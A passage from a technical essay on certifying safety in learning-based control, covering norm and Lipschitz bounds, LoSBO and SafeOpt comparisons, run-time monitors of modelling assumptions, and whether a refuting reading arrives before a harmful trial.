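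Csáji and Horváth (2022), in *Nonparametric, Nonasymptotic Confidence Bands with Paley-Wiener Kernels for Band-Limited Functions*, turn this into an upper confidence bound on the norm. For exact readings, they assume that:

- f has no frequencies above a known η.
- |f(x)| is at most 1 for settings between 0 and 1.
- The integral of f² outside that range is at most a known small number δ₀.
- The settings are independent random draws, spread uniformly over the range.

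Then, with probability at least 1 − α,

‖f‖² ≤ (average of the squared readings) + √(ln(1/α) / (2n)) + δ₀.

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality and accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose 100 readings have an average square of 0.3, δ₀ is 0.01 and α is 0.05. Then the squared norm is at most 0.43 and the norm is at most 0.66.

This is consistent with the earlier proof, which needed functions of unlimited norm, because the assumptions exclude those functions before anyone takes a reading. Gamboa and Roustant (2025) note in *Non-asymptotic confidence regions on RKHS. The Paley-Wiener and standard Sobolev space cases* that the assumptions already limit the squared norm to 1 + δ₀. Csáji and Horváth use η = 30 in their experiments, and for that value the slope of f is at most 53.5 times its norm. The assumptions alone therefore confirm a Lipschitz bound of 54, and the 100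 readings lower it to about 35.

Csáji and Horváth then compute intervals for f from the earlier error bound, replacing B² with the new limit. Gamboa and Roustant call the result "overly optimistic" because it considers only minimum-norm interpolants. That criticism seems mistaken, because the minimum-norm interpolant through f's values never has a larger norm than f, so the intervals contain f whenever the norm bound is valid. In Gamboa and Roustant's own tests, the norm bound was if anything too cautious. Bounds with a nominal confidence of 75% held in about 98% of 200 samples, although the tests took the limits on f from the known test function.

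*Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions by Improved Norm Bounds* (Csáji and Horváth, 2025) tightens the bound and allows settings to be drawn from any known distribution that covers the whole space. The user must still supply the band limit η. Data cannot even refute η on its own, because some function with that band limit passes through any finite set of points. Drawing settings at random is also a problem for safe exploration, since the draws would include harmful settings.

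Bounds on other norms are harder to confirm. Gamboa and Roustant also study a Sobolev norm, which adds the integral of f′² to that of f². If the instruments measure f′ as well as f, and the engineer knows a limit on f² + f′², much the same argument works. When f′ isn't measured, they assume a known limit on the share of the squared norm that comes from high frequencies. They estimate that this approach needs more than 4,100 readings if only the slowest cosine wave counts as low-frequency, and more than 91,000 if the slowest two do. To bring the number of readings down to a practical level, they also assume that the contributions of faster waves shrink at a known rate. One of their formulas shows that this assumption already limits |f′|, so it implies a Lipschitz bound.

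### When the function is a neural network

If f is a neural network whose weights we know, we can compute an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant from those weights, without running the network on any input.

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies an activation function to every resulting number. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It never increases the distance between two numbers, so the network can stretch distances by at most the product of its matrices' largest stretch factors. This product is a valid Lipschitz bound, but *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes it as highly conservative. Computing the smallest valid bound, called the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network.

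LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, lies between these extremes. It uses the fact that when the input to a ReLU changes, the output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains how the method expresses this as quadratic constraints. LipSDP then searches for the smallest bound that follows from the constraints, using semidefinite programming, a standard form of convex optimisation. The constraints hold for every pair of inputs, so the bound does too, which sampling could never establish.

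A network with two ReLUs can compute max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which is |x|. Each of its two weight matrices stretches distances by up to √2, so the product bound is 2. LipSDP also accounts for how the weights combine, and it returns the true constant, 1. The network's slope is the first ReLU's slope minus the second's, and since both lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 in size.

LipSDP needs a great deal of computation for deep networks. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into small ones and solve them layer by layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to the depth. Their latest version also bounds the slope within a chosen region of inputs. As the region shrinks, the bound approaches the exact slope at its centre. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses bounds of this kind to analyse the stability of machines with a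 network in the control loop. Exact methods still take exponential time, according to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026).

Large language models are much harder to bound usefully. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports on transformers, the type of network behind such models, that were trained to keep the Lipschitz constant below a computed limit. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted internet text with 21% accuracy. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary model of that kind required a limit of 10²⁶⁴. That limit is a valid upper bound, but using it in the Lipschitz rule would certify practically nothing beyond the inputs already tested.

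Even a tight bound covers only the network. Suppose a network sets the motor current of a robot arm, and a computation proves that the current changes by at most 3 amperes per unit of input. The safety margin also depends on how sharply the arm responds to current, which varies with its load, its joints and the floor it stands on. If the margin changes by at most W per ampere, it changes by at most 3W per unit of input. The computation proves the bound of 3, but W describes the physical world and is as hard to confirm as any other Lipschitz bound.

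### Almost Lipschitz

Data can sometimes confirm a weaker claim than a Lipschitz bound at every setting. Property testing, a branch of computer science, looks for fast tests that distinguish objects with some property from objects that are far from having it. *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy* (Jha and Raskhodnikova, 2011) presents such tests for Lipschitz bounds on finite lists of settings.

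They call a function ε-far from Lipschitz if its values must change on at least a fraction ε of the settings for it to satisfy the bound. For n settings in a row, their test takes a number of steps proportional to log(n)/ε. It always accepts a function that satisfies the bound, and rejects one that is ε-far with probability at least two thirds. A function that is ε-far passes five independent runs with probability at most 1 in 243. Five passes are therefore strong evidence that f could be made to satisfy the bound by changing its values on fewer than a fraction ε of the settings.

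Knowing that f is close to a Lipschitz function doesn't limit how bad the exceptions are. Suppose there are 10,000 settings, and f is 1 at all but 50 neighbouring ones, where it is −0.25. Changing those 50 values to 1 would make f constant, so f is within 0.5% of a Lipschitz function. A test with ε = 1% may therefore accept it, although all 50 settings are harmful. If the best performance lies next to such a region, an optimiser will move towards it.

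Jha and Raskhodnikova also show how to repair a function with a local filter, a procedure that reads f at a few settings and returns the value of a nearby function g that satisfies the bound everywhere. This solves the problem in data privacy, because a database can publish g instead of f. A physician cannot make this substitution in a stimulation therapy, because the patient feels the effect of f regardless of what the filter returns.

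### Confidence bands that adapt to smoothness

Statisticians have studied the closely related problem of building a confidence band that is narrow when f is smooth and wide when f is rough, without assuming beforehand which it is. Estimates of f can adapt to unknown smoothness, but *On Nonparametric Confidence Intervals* (Low, 1997) proved that confidence intervals for a density's value at a point generally cannot. An interval that keeps its coverage for every function in a rough class must be about as wide for a smooth f as the roughest functions in the class require.

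The same conflict arises in regression. Ignoring constants, a million noisy readings determine a function's value at a given setting to within about 0.01 if its slope is bounded, and to within about 0.004 if its curvature is bounded. An interval that is valid for every function with bounded slope must be about 0.01 wide even when f has bounded curvature, because the data can't rule out a bump, this time one so small that the noise hides it.

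Cai and Low (2004), in *An Adaptation Theory for Nonparametric Confidence Intervals*, developed a way to calculate how much adaptation a given pair of classes allows. Knowing that a function is monotone or convex also helps. For both shapes, Cai, Low and Xia (2013) constructed intervals that are nearly as short as possible for each individual function.

*Confidence Bands in Density Estimation* (Giné and Nickl, 2010) restricts f to functions that satisfy a condition now known as self-similarity. As we approximate such a function at finer and finer resolutions, each twice as fine as the last, the error shrinks at a steady rate from some resolution onwards. We can then infer the rate at resolutions we cannot observe from the rate at those we can. The condition excludes functions that look flat at coarse resolution but have a narrow dip, because they break this pattern.

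Giné and Nickl prove that the excluded functions are rare in a topological sense, because they form a nowhere dense set, which does not fill even a small neighbourhood of any function. This is a good reason to consider the condition mild for statistics in general, but it does not give the probability that a particular machine is an exception. The guarantee is also for large samples. To use it with a fixed number of readings, an engineer would have to state how steady the rate is and at which resolution it sets in, and the readings cannot confirm either. The methods that extrapolate an RKHS norm from a series of grids have the same weakness.

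### Resting safety on a bound that engineers can judge

Fiedler and colleagues argue that if a safety guarantee needs an assumption that its data cannot confirm, engineers should at least be able to judge whether the assumption is reasonable. They therefore propose removing the norm bound B from the safety mechanism. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), relies instead on a Lipschitz bound L and a limit E on the size of the measurement errors.

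LoSBO changes one step of SafeOpt. After a reading y at the setting x, another setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

In the robot arm example, with L = 2, h = 1 and E = 0.2, a reading of 4 at speed 12 certifies speeds up to 13.4. The Gaussian process is still used, but only to choose which certified setting to try next. A poor kernel or a low β may slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

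The proof is by induction. The seed set is safe by assumption. Suppose that every setting in the current safe set is safe, and that LoSBO tries one of them, x. The true value f(x) is at least y − E. By the Lipschitz bound, f(x′) is at least f(x) − L · d(x, x′), so f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for every setting x′ that LoSBO adds. The enlarged set is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to every later round. There is no failure probability δ because none of the assumptions is probabilistic. The argument uses the Lipschitz bound only between a tried setting and the settings it certifies, so f may be steeper deep inside a harmful region.

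Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with several versions of SafeOpt on 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, running each method 10,000 times per function. They measured performance by how far the recommended setting exceeds the safety threshold, as a share of what the best setting achieves.

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a harmful trial | Harmful runs, worst function | Final performance |
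|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The SafeOpt rows show how much a wrong norm bound hurts performance, whether it is too low or too high. LoSBO matched or beat every version of SafeOpt on each measure, although Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that it always explores well and suspect that it sometimes does not. Its safety record was perfect, but the slope bound L was valid practically by construction, because they computed it for each function by evaluating that function on a fine grid and adding 10%. The experiment shows how LoSBO performs with a valid L, but not how an engineer would find one.

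But L is no easier to confirm from data than B. Every argument against confirming a bound also applies to L, and the five readings of 1 are still compatible with a slope of 10. Fiedler and colleagues do not claim that L is easier to confirm. They reject the usual methods of estimating L for this purpose, because those methods need readings and every reading must already be safe.

Fiedler argues that practitioners can judge a claim about L, a bound on the function's slope, in "stark contrast" to a claim about an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to decide case by case whether it is credible. Simulation gives only limited support for L, because the difference between the simulator and the real machine is itself an unknown function.

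Physical knowledge can give stronger support for a bound. A 2-kilowatt heater cannot warm a kilogram of water faster than about 0.48 degrees per second, whatever its controller does. This Lipschitz bound on temperature as a function of time follows from the conservation of energy, the heat capacity of water and the rating of the heater, all of which people have tested far more severely than they could on any single machine. The bound is still not certain, because the tank might be half empty, in which case the water could warm twice as fast. But the engineer can see from the derivation which facts the bound depends on, and can check the water level with a gauge before switching on the heater.

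## What do run-time monitors of modelling assumptions check?

Engineers can also keep testing an assumption while the system operates. A program that does this is called a run-time monitor. Most monitors have four parts: a stated assumption, a test statistic that the program updates after each observation, a rule for raising the alarm, and a fallback action, such as switching to a simpler controller.

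For a norm bound B, the test statistic could be ‖s‖, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant s. The program would raise the alarm when ‖s‖ exceeds B and then return the system to its seed set. If the readings are exact, this monitor never raises a false alarm, however often it runs, because data cannot contradict a valid bound. The same is true if the errors have a known limit that the program allows for. Random noise makes repeated testing harder.

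### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

Suppose a test rejects a valid assumption 5% of the time. A monitor that applies it to 20 separate batches of data will raise at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each test reuses all the earlier data, the results are correlated and this probability rises more slowly. When the test checks the average of normally distributed readings, the probability is about 25% after 20 tests and 37% after 100, but it still approaches 100% if testing never stops.

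One remedy is to allow a smaller error at each successive sample size, as Genin and Kelly do. Another is a time-uniform test, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen α, however long the test runs. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains such tests as a form of gambling. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, at every step, bets all the money they have against the model. Each bet must be fair, meaning that its expected payoff per unit staked is at most 1 under every probability the model allows. The monitor raises the alarm when the gambler's money reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

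If the model is right, the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds 1, even if the gambler stops on reaching 20. Let p be the probability of ever reaching 20. The expected wealth is then at least 20p, so p is at most 0.05. This is Ville's inequality.

In the paper's main example, an agent moves along a line of cells. The model gives a move to the right a success probability between 0.65 and 0.85, but a wind that the model omits raises it to 0.95. One fair bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if it fails. Under the model, the bet's expected payoff is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. With the wind, the money typically grows by about 4.6% per move and reaches 20 times its starting value after about 67 moves to the right.

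Nobody knows in advance which betting strategies will win, so Kurečka and colleagues run 300 randomly chosen ones side by side and average their wealth. They tested this monitor and several others on 925 combinations of a simulated environment and a model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps each. In the 148 combinations where the model was right, every monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Limiting a monitor's false alarms does not limit how many alarms it misses. For example, a gambler whose bets always pay exactly 1 never raises an alarm. To measure missed alarms, Kurečka and colleagues compared their monitor and two older designs with an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. Their monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which the ideal one raised an alarm, while the older designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. These figures exclude the runs in which even the ideal monitor raised no alarm,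 about a tenth of all runs with a wrong model.

A monitor's test statistic also limits what it can detect. One of the older designs uses only the probability that the model gave to each outcome. In the line example, the model's central estimate is a 25% failure rate for moves in either direction. With the wind, 5% of moves to the right and 45% of moves to the left fail. If the agent moves in each direction half the time, the overall failure rate is still exactly 25%, so this design can't detect the wind. A monitor that also records the agent's position can. In the tests with windy grids, it raised the alarm in three times as many runs.

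*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the betting method to barrier certificates, a kind of safety proof. A barrier certificate gives each state of a system a danger score of zero or more. The score must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.02, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 2%, again by Ville's inequality. A score learned from data may break the second condition in some states, so the monitor bets that the score will rise and raises the alarm when its winnings reach 1/α.

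The condition covers every state, but the monitor can test it only along the path the system takes. The limit on false alarms applies to each episode separately, so with α = 0.05 a valid certificate may cause up to five false alarms per hundred episodes on average. Cao and colleagues point out that an alarm means the condition has lost statistical support and does not predict harm. In their tests on a robot controller that learns from images and instructions, triggering a predefined intervention after an alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs, and the monitoring took only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

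### Searching for parameters that fit

Many models have adjustable parameters, and a single prediction doesn't test every possible setting of them. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks whether any parameter values would let a model reproduce a recorded stretch of behaviour, called a trace, to within a tolerance ε. The monitor doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, but it does require a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the model's output can change with its parameters. For a neural network, a valid bound can be calculated from the weights.

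ModelGuard draws parameter values at random and runs the model with each. If one run matches the trace to within ε, the program labels the trace consistent. This label is certainly correct, because a trace is consistent if any parameter values produce a match, and the values used in that run do.

When the parameter values tested fail to match the trace, the program can also rule out nearby values. In the first case study, the Lipschitz constant is 3.47 and the tolerance ε is 0.005. If the model's output misses the trace by 0.352, it is 0.347 outside the tolerance. Changing every parameter by less than 0.347 / 3.47 = 0.1 cannot close that gap, so the program can rule out all of those values. If no sample matches, the program labels the trace inconsistent and reports a confidence, which is the share of the parameter range it has ruled out. A confidence of 0.9 is therefore not a 90% probability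 that the model is wrong, since matching values may still exist in the remaining tenth of the range.

Measuring overlapping neighbourhoods exactly would take too long, so ModelGuard computes a lower limit on the share, with a probability δ that this limit is too high. The formula printed in the paper divides by zero because it assigns all of δ to one of two sources of error. Splitting δ equally between them fixes this. With the corrected formula and δ = 0.05, a confidence of 0.9 requires at least 333,000 samples.

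| System | Traces | Labelled consistent | Average confidence for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (simulated) | 40 | 20 | above 0.9 |
| Underwater vehicle (simulated) | 36 | 21 | above 0.8 |
| Model racing car (real) | 88 | 55 | about 0.6 |

Half of the 36 underwater traces came from a vehicle with a damaged fin. The model was consistent with 21 traces, so at least three of those came from the damaged vehicle. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a model is true. Like a smoothness bound that fits the data so far, the model has only not been refuted yet, and the next trace may match none of its parameter values.

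Finding a match took less than half a second in these studies, but reaching high confidence in an "inconsistent" label took too long to be useful during operation. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest treating a trace as suspect if no match turns up quickly. In four runs of the racing car, two of which ended in a crash, this rule could have warned 3 seconds before a crash. But an alarm raised this early carries little or no confidence, and four runs are too few to estimate how often such alarms would be false.

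### Comparing a new trajectory with old data

Jin and colleagues work without a model, treating the system as an unknown function that takes its recent outputs and gives the next one. From earlier recordings, a slope bound L and limits on the noise, they compute a ceiling and a floor for this function, much as Milanese and Novara do. Given a new trajectory, they search for errors within the noise limits that would place every step between the floor and the ceiling. If there are none, no system that fits the earlier data and satisfies L could have produced the trajectory.

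Even if the search succeeds, the trajectory may still be impossible for every such system, so Jin and colleagues say that their test can invalidate a model but not validate one. One reason is that the test compares each new step with the old data but not with the other new steps. Two new steps could both lie between the floor and the ceiling but violate L because they start from almost the same state and lead to very different outputs.

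One experiment tested the method on a simulated swarm of three vehicles. The earlier data came from vehicles that steered towards the centre of the swarm, and the 20 new trajectories came from vehicles that steered away from it. With few earlier data points, the test flagged none of the 20, but it flagged more of them as the data grew from 16 points to 208. Less data moves the floor and the ceiling further apart, which can cause missed alarms but not false ones.

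A slope bound that is too low does the opposite, because it puts the floor and the ceiling too close together. When L is unknown, Jin and colleagues estimate it from the earlier data with their version of the LACKI rule, which tends to underestimate it. An alarm may then mean only that the estimate was too low. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because all 20 trajectories came from the other behaviour, so every alarm was correct.

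### Retreating when confidence falls

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, connect the monitor directly to a backup controller. They tested their design on a quadrotor learning to follow a vertical path without hitting the floor or ceiling. An approximate model predicts the quadrotor's acceleration from the motor thrust, and the rest of the acceleration is an unknown disturbance that depends on height and speed.

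A Gaussian process fitted to flight data gives an interval that has a 95% probability of containing the disturbance at each height and speed. The program then computes a safe region of states from which the backup controller can avoid the floor and the ceiling, as long as the disturbance stays within its intervals. The learning controller may do anything inside this region, and the backup controller takes over at the edge.

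The backup controller also takes over when new readings suggest that the intervals may be wrong. The program keeps updating the Gaussian process and recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies in the original interval. If the readings shift the estimate by one standard deviation, this probability falls from 95% to about 83%. The designer chooses how low the probability must fall before the backup controller takes over, and the learning controller resumes once the probability recovers.

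This check covers only the current state. Fisac and colleagues also describe a stronger check, which calculates the probability that the intervals are correct everywhere along some boundary enclosing the vehicle's state. If they are, the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely. The experiments used the weaker check because the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

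In one experiment, the quadrotor flew with an assumed disturbance limit of 2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan that blew at it from the floor and affected it more strongly near the ground. Without the confidence check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly. With the check, it retreated and stayed out of the affected area for the rest of the flight.

In another flight, the monitor corrected a mistake in the analysis itself. After 10 seconds, the program computed new intervals from the little data it had, and the resulting safe region was too large. Further readings soon came close to the edges of the intervals, so the backup controller repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground until the program computed better intervals from 20 seconds of data.

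These flights are good evidence that the design can work on real hardware, but the paper reports no rates of false or missed alarms. The confidence figure also depends on the kernel, whose parameters stay fixed until the program next recomputes the intervals. During that time, the Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the quadrotor has taken readings, not on their values, so a surprising reading changes the estimate without widening the uncertainty. If the length scale is too long, the uncertainty can therefore be far too small at heights the quadrotor has not yet visited.

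### Combining several monitors

A safety proof usually needs more than one assumption. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, give each assumption its own monitor, which outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. They calibrate the confidences on recorded runs, so that an assumption holds about 80% of the time when its monitor outputs 0.8.

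If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their confidences is to multiply them. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is correct if the assumptions fail independently. In the worst case they never fail together, so the probability that both hold is only 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The paper proves bounds on the product's error, but only for two monitors and under several independence conditions.

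Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. For each vehicle, one monitor estimated whether it had started in, or was still in, the conditions that the proof covers. The other used ModelGuard to check the model of the vehicle's motion. The table shows how well each confidence predicted safety. A score is the probability that a randomly chosen safe case received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

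| Confidence | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions covered by the proof | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model of motion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone, but it was sometimes too high. When the researchers sorted its values into ten bands, those in the worst band exceeded the observed frequency of safe outcomes by about 0.18 in both studies.

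Calibration requires runs in which the engineers know whether each assumption held. They can arrange this in a simulator, for instance by making the hill steeper or jamming a fin. To calibrate a monitor for a norm bound B, they would need many functions that resemble the real one and whose norms they know. The simulation-based estimates of B also require functions that resemble the real one.

### Discarding candidate models

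A system can also start with several models and discard those that turn out to be wrong. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) pair each candidate model with a proof of which actions are safe if that model is accurate. The controller takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, it removes the candidates that the latest observation contradicts, which usually lets it choose from more actions.

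The theorem guarantees safety if at least one candidate model is accurate. No observation can contradict an accurate model, so it stays on the list, and every action the controller takes is safe under it. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, an unknown factor scaled the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method caused no crashes, while an earlier method caused 204. The candidates included the true factor, so the experiment met the theorem's main condition by design.

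If no candidate is accurate, the theorem does not apply. Suppose a car can brake at up to 6 m/s² under one candidate and 8 m/s² under another, but the road is icy and the true limit is 3 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the controller keeps a distance of just over 33 metres, which is enough under both candidates, but the car needs 67 metres to stop. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² fits both candidates, so both stay on the list. If the car brakes as hard as it can, it slows at only 3 m/s², which contradicts both candidates and leaves the list empty.

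When no models remain, the printed algorithm permits every action, because it allows any action that is safe under all the remaining models, and that condition is trivially true when there are none. The controller loses all its restrictions just when the data have refuted the assumption behind the guarantee. Programmers can easily correct this by treating an empty list as an alarm, but they must then supply a fallback action, and none of the candidates' proofs shows that this action is safe.

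The method helps little when the candidates are smoothness bounds. Suppose the list contains B = 1, B = 2 and B = 4. Every function that satisfies one of the smaller bounds also satisfies B = 4, so acting safely under all three is the same as acting safely under B = 4. Discarding the smaller bounds therefore gives the controller no extra freedom. If the data refute B = 4, they also refute the other two, which leaves the list empty.

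## Will a refutation come before the harm?

A monitor can prevent a harmful trial only if it raises the alarm before that trial. Whether it does so depends on where f is rough and which settings the system tries first.

### How often a low bound leads to harm

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often SafeOpt makes a harmful trial when its norm bound is wrong. They generated a random function in the same way as a test set of functions with norm 10, and set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value. They ran SafeOpt on this function 10,000 times for each β, each time with a random safe starting point and fresh noise. When they calculated β from a norm bound, they set δ to 0.01.

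| How SafeOpt set β | Runs with a harmful trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| From the correct norm, B = 10 | 0 |
| From B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| β = 2, the common shortcut | 2,862 |

If B = 2.5 had been valid, at most about 100 of those runs should have included a harmful trial. The shortcut did even worse because a β calculated from B = 2.5 is always above 2.5, which widens the intervals.

This function was unusually hard. Its failure rates match the worst among the 100 functions in the comparison with LoSBO, where the average for B = 2.5 was only 0.86%. The promised limit of δ = 1% applies to each function separately, which matters because a robot has only one f. An engineer who tested B = 2.5 on many random functions and looked only at the average would have noticed nothing wrong, because the average was below 1%.

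In another test, SafeOpt had the correct norm but a kernel whose length scale was four times too long. The paper reports harmful trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but both are far above 1%.

No one seems to have independently replicated these counts. A 2025 summary by Fiedler and colleagues reuses the results of the 2024 paper. The closest later evidence comes from Tokmak and colleagues. Their SafeOpt run on an artificial function also made unsafe trials when the norm bound was too low, but they did only one run for each bound, so the test gives no failure rate. In their simulated machines, a small bound also led to frequent violations, including crashes of a lunar lander. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and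 Robot Learning* mentions a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues, who reported safety violations after misspecifying the parameters of their Gaussian process.

None of the SafeOpt versions in the table had a monitor for its assumptions, although one step of the algorithm could serve as one. SafeOpt intersects each confidence interval with all the earlier ones at the same setting. If the intersection is empty, the intervals cannot all contain the value of f there. This should happen with probability at most δ if the assumptions hold. The published algorithm has no instruction for handling an empty intersection.

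The counts therefore don't show how many of the 1,338 harmful runs a monitor would have stopped in time. To reduce the harmful runs to the 100 that δ allows, the monitor would have needed to give early warning in about 93% of them.

### Harm at a certified setting refutes the assumptions

Suppose that measurements are exact and the system tries only settings it has certified as safe. A setting is certified if every function that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data so far has a value of at least h there. If the system then tries the setting and measures a value below h, none of those functions fits the new measurement, so the data have refuted the assumptions.

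This argument works for L, B or any other assumption, as long as the monitor tests exactly the assumption that the system used for certification. Such a monitor never misses a harmful trial, but the harm may be the first evidence that the assumption is false.

In the two-point kernel example, a reading that refutes the smoothness assumption may or may not be harmful. The reading at 0 was 1, and B = 2 implied that f(ln 2) lies between −1 and 2. If safety requires f to be at least h = −1, the setting ln 2 is certified safe. Suppose the engineer then tries it and reads −1.3. The interpolant's norm rises to 2.31, which refutes B = 2, but the harm has already happened. A reading of 2.3 would refute B = 2 without causing harm, since it is equally far from the predicted value of 0.5 and so gives the same norm, but is above h.

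A more sophisticated monitor could not have warned the engineer earlier without risking a false alarm. Before the trial at ln 2, the only reading was f(0) = 1, and many functions with a norm below 2 fit that reading. An alarm at that point would have been false for all of them. Whenever the data do not refute the assumptions, an alarm could be false, because some function that satisfies the assumptions would have produced the same data.

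### Noise can hide the harm

With noisy measurements, a harmful trial may not refute anything. Suppose the robot arm's engineer assumes L = 2, the threshold is h = 1, and each reading may be off by up to η = 0.2. A reading of 5 at speed 10 certifies speeds up to 11.9, because 5 − 0.2 − 2 × 1.9 = 1. If the true margin at 11.9 is 0.9, the trial is harmful and L = 2 is too low. The reading there can be anything from 0.7 to 1.1, but it refutes the assumptions only if it is below 0.8, and if it is above 1 the trial looks safe.

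A safe trial can also look unsafe, as when the true margin is 1.1 but the reading is 0.9. Fiedler and colleagues point out that such a reading could trigger a costly emergency stop. They suggest doubling the error allowance E in LoSBO, as they did in their own experiments. With the doubled allowance, every reading at a certified setting is at least h if the assumptions hold, so any reading below h refutes them.

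A harm smaller than η can still go undetected if the allowance is doubled, but not if it is tripled. In the example, an allowance of 0.6 certifies speeds up to 11.7. If the assumptions hold, the reading at that speed must be at least 5 − 2 × 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.2. If the true margin is below 1, the reading must be below 1.2, so every harmful trial again refutes the assumptions. The maximum certified speed is only 0.2 units lower than with the original allowance. If the noise is normally distributed, however, no finite allowance makes detection certain, because any reading is possible.

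### When the warning comes early

The data can refute the assumption before any harm occurs only if f is rougher than assumed at safe settings, and the system tries enough of those settings to detect this before it reaches a harmful one.

Suppose measurements are exact again, and the arm's true margin at speed 10 + u is 5 − 0.8u². The slope steepens steadily and exceeds the assumed limit of 2 beyond speed 11.25, but the margin stays above the threshold of 1 until about 12.24. An engineer who raises the speed by 0.25 at a time will measure a margin of 3.75 at speed 11.25 and 3.2 at 11.5. The slope between these readings is 2.2, which refutes L = 2 well before any harm.

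A second engineer, with the same machine and the same assumption, always tries the highest certified speed. The first trial, at 12, gives a reading of 1.8, which is consistent with L = 2 and certifies speeds up to 12.4. The margin at 12.4 is only 0.39, so the second trial is harmful, and it is also the first to refute the bound.

Some functions show almost no sign of roughness at safe settings. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a fixed factor at every step. If the state starts at 1, after 100,000 steps it is about 0.000000002 with a factor of 0.9998 and 0.00005 with 0.9999, but 22,000 with 1.0001. A learner that compared the first two results would conclude that the factor hardly matters. At safe settings, the steep rise is visible only when the factor is within a few hundred-thousandths of 1.

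An exact reading v at setting x adds (v − s(x))² / P(x)² to the interpolant's squared norm, and this increase is the reading's evidence against a norm bound B. The bound is refuted before any harm if harmless readings push the squared norm above B². In the earlier example with five readings of 1 and an unseen dip, a further reading of −0.25 at the bottom of the dip raises the norm from 1.22 to 3.73. If h = 0 and B = 2, that setting had been certified safe, and the trial that refutes the bound is itself harmful.

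### Certifying with a larger bound

One remedy is to certify settings with a larger bound than the one that triggers the alarm. Suppose the engineer in the two-point example keeps the alarm at a norm of 2 but certifies with B = 4. The interval at ln 2 widens to about −2.85 to 3.85, which extends below h = −1, so the engineer can no longer certify the setting.

The reading at 0 now certifies settings only up to about 0.13, rather than ln 2 (about 0.69). At 0.13, a function with a norm of at most 2 must lie between 0.05 and 1.71, so a reading of −0.5 there would refute the assumed norm bound without causing harm.

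The arm's engineer can do the same by certifying with L = 4 and keeping the alarm at 2. The highest certified speed is then 11, where the measured margin is 4.2. The next is 11.8, where the margin is 2.41. The slope between these readings is 2.24, which exceeds 2, so the alarm sounds while the margin is still well above 1.

A single reading can still exceed both bounds at once. At setting 0.13 in the kernel example, a reading of −1.3 raises the interpolant's norm to about 4.7, which refutes both bounds and is harmful. Until the alarm sounds, the squared norm of the interpolant is at most 4, and a harmful reading at a certified setting must raise it above 16. The reading must therefore differ from the prediction by more than √12 · P(x), or about 3.5 times the power function. If B = 2 were used for both purposes and the norm were already close to 2, a reading much closer to the prediction could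 be harmful without any earlier warning.

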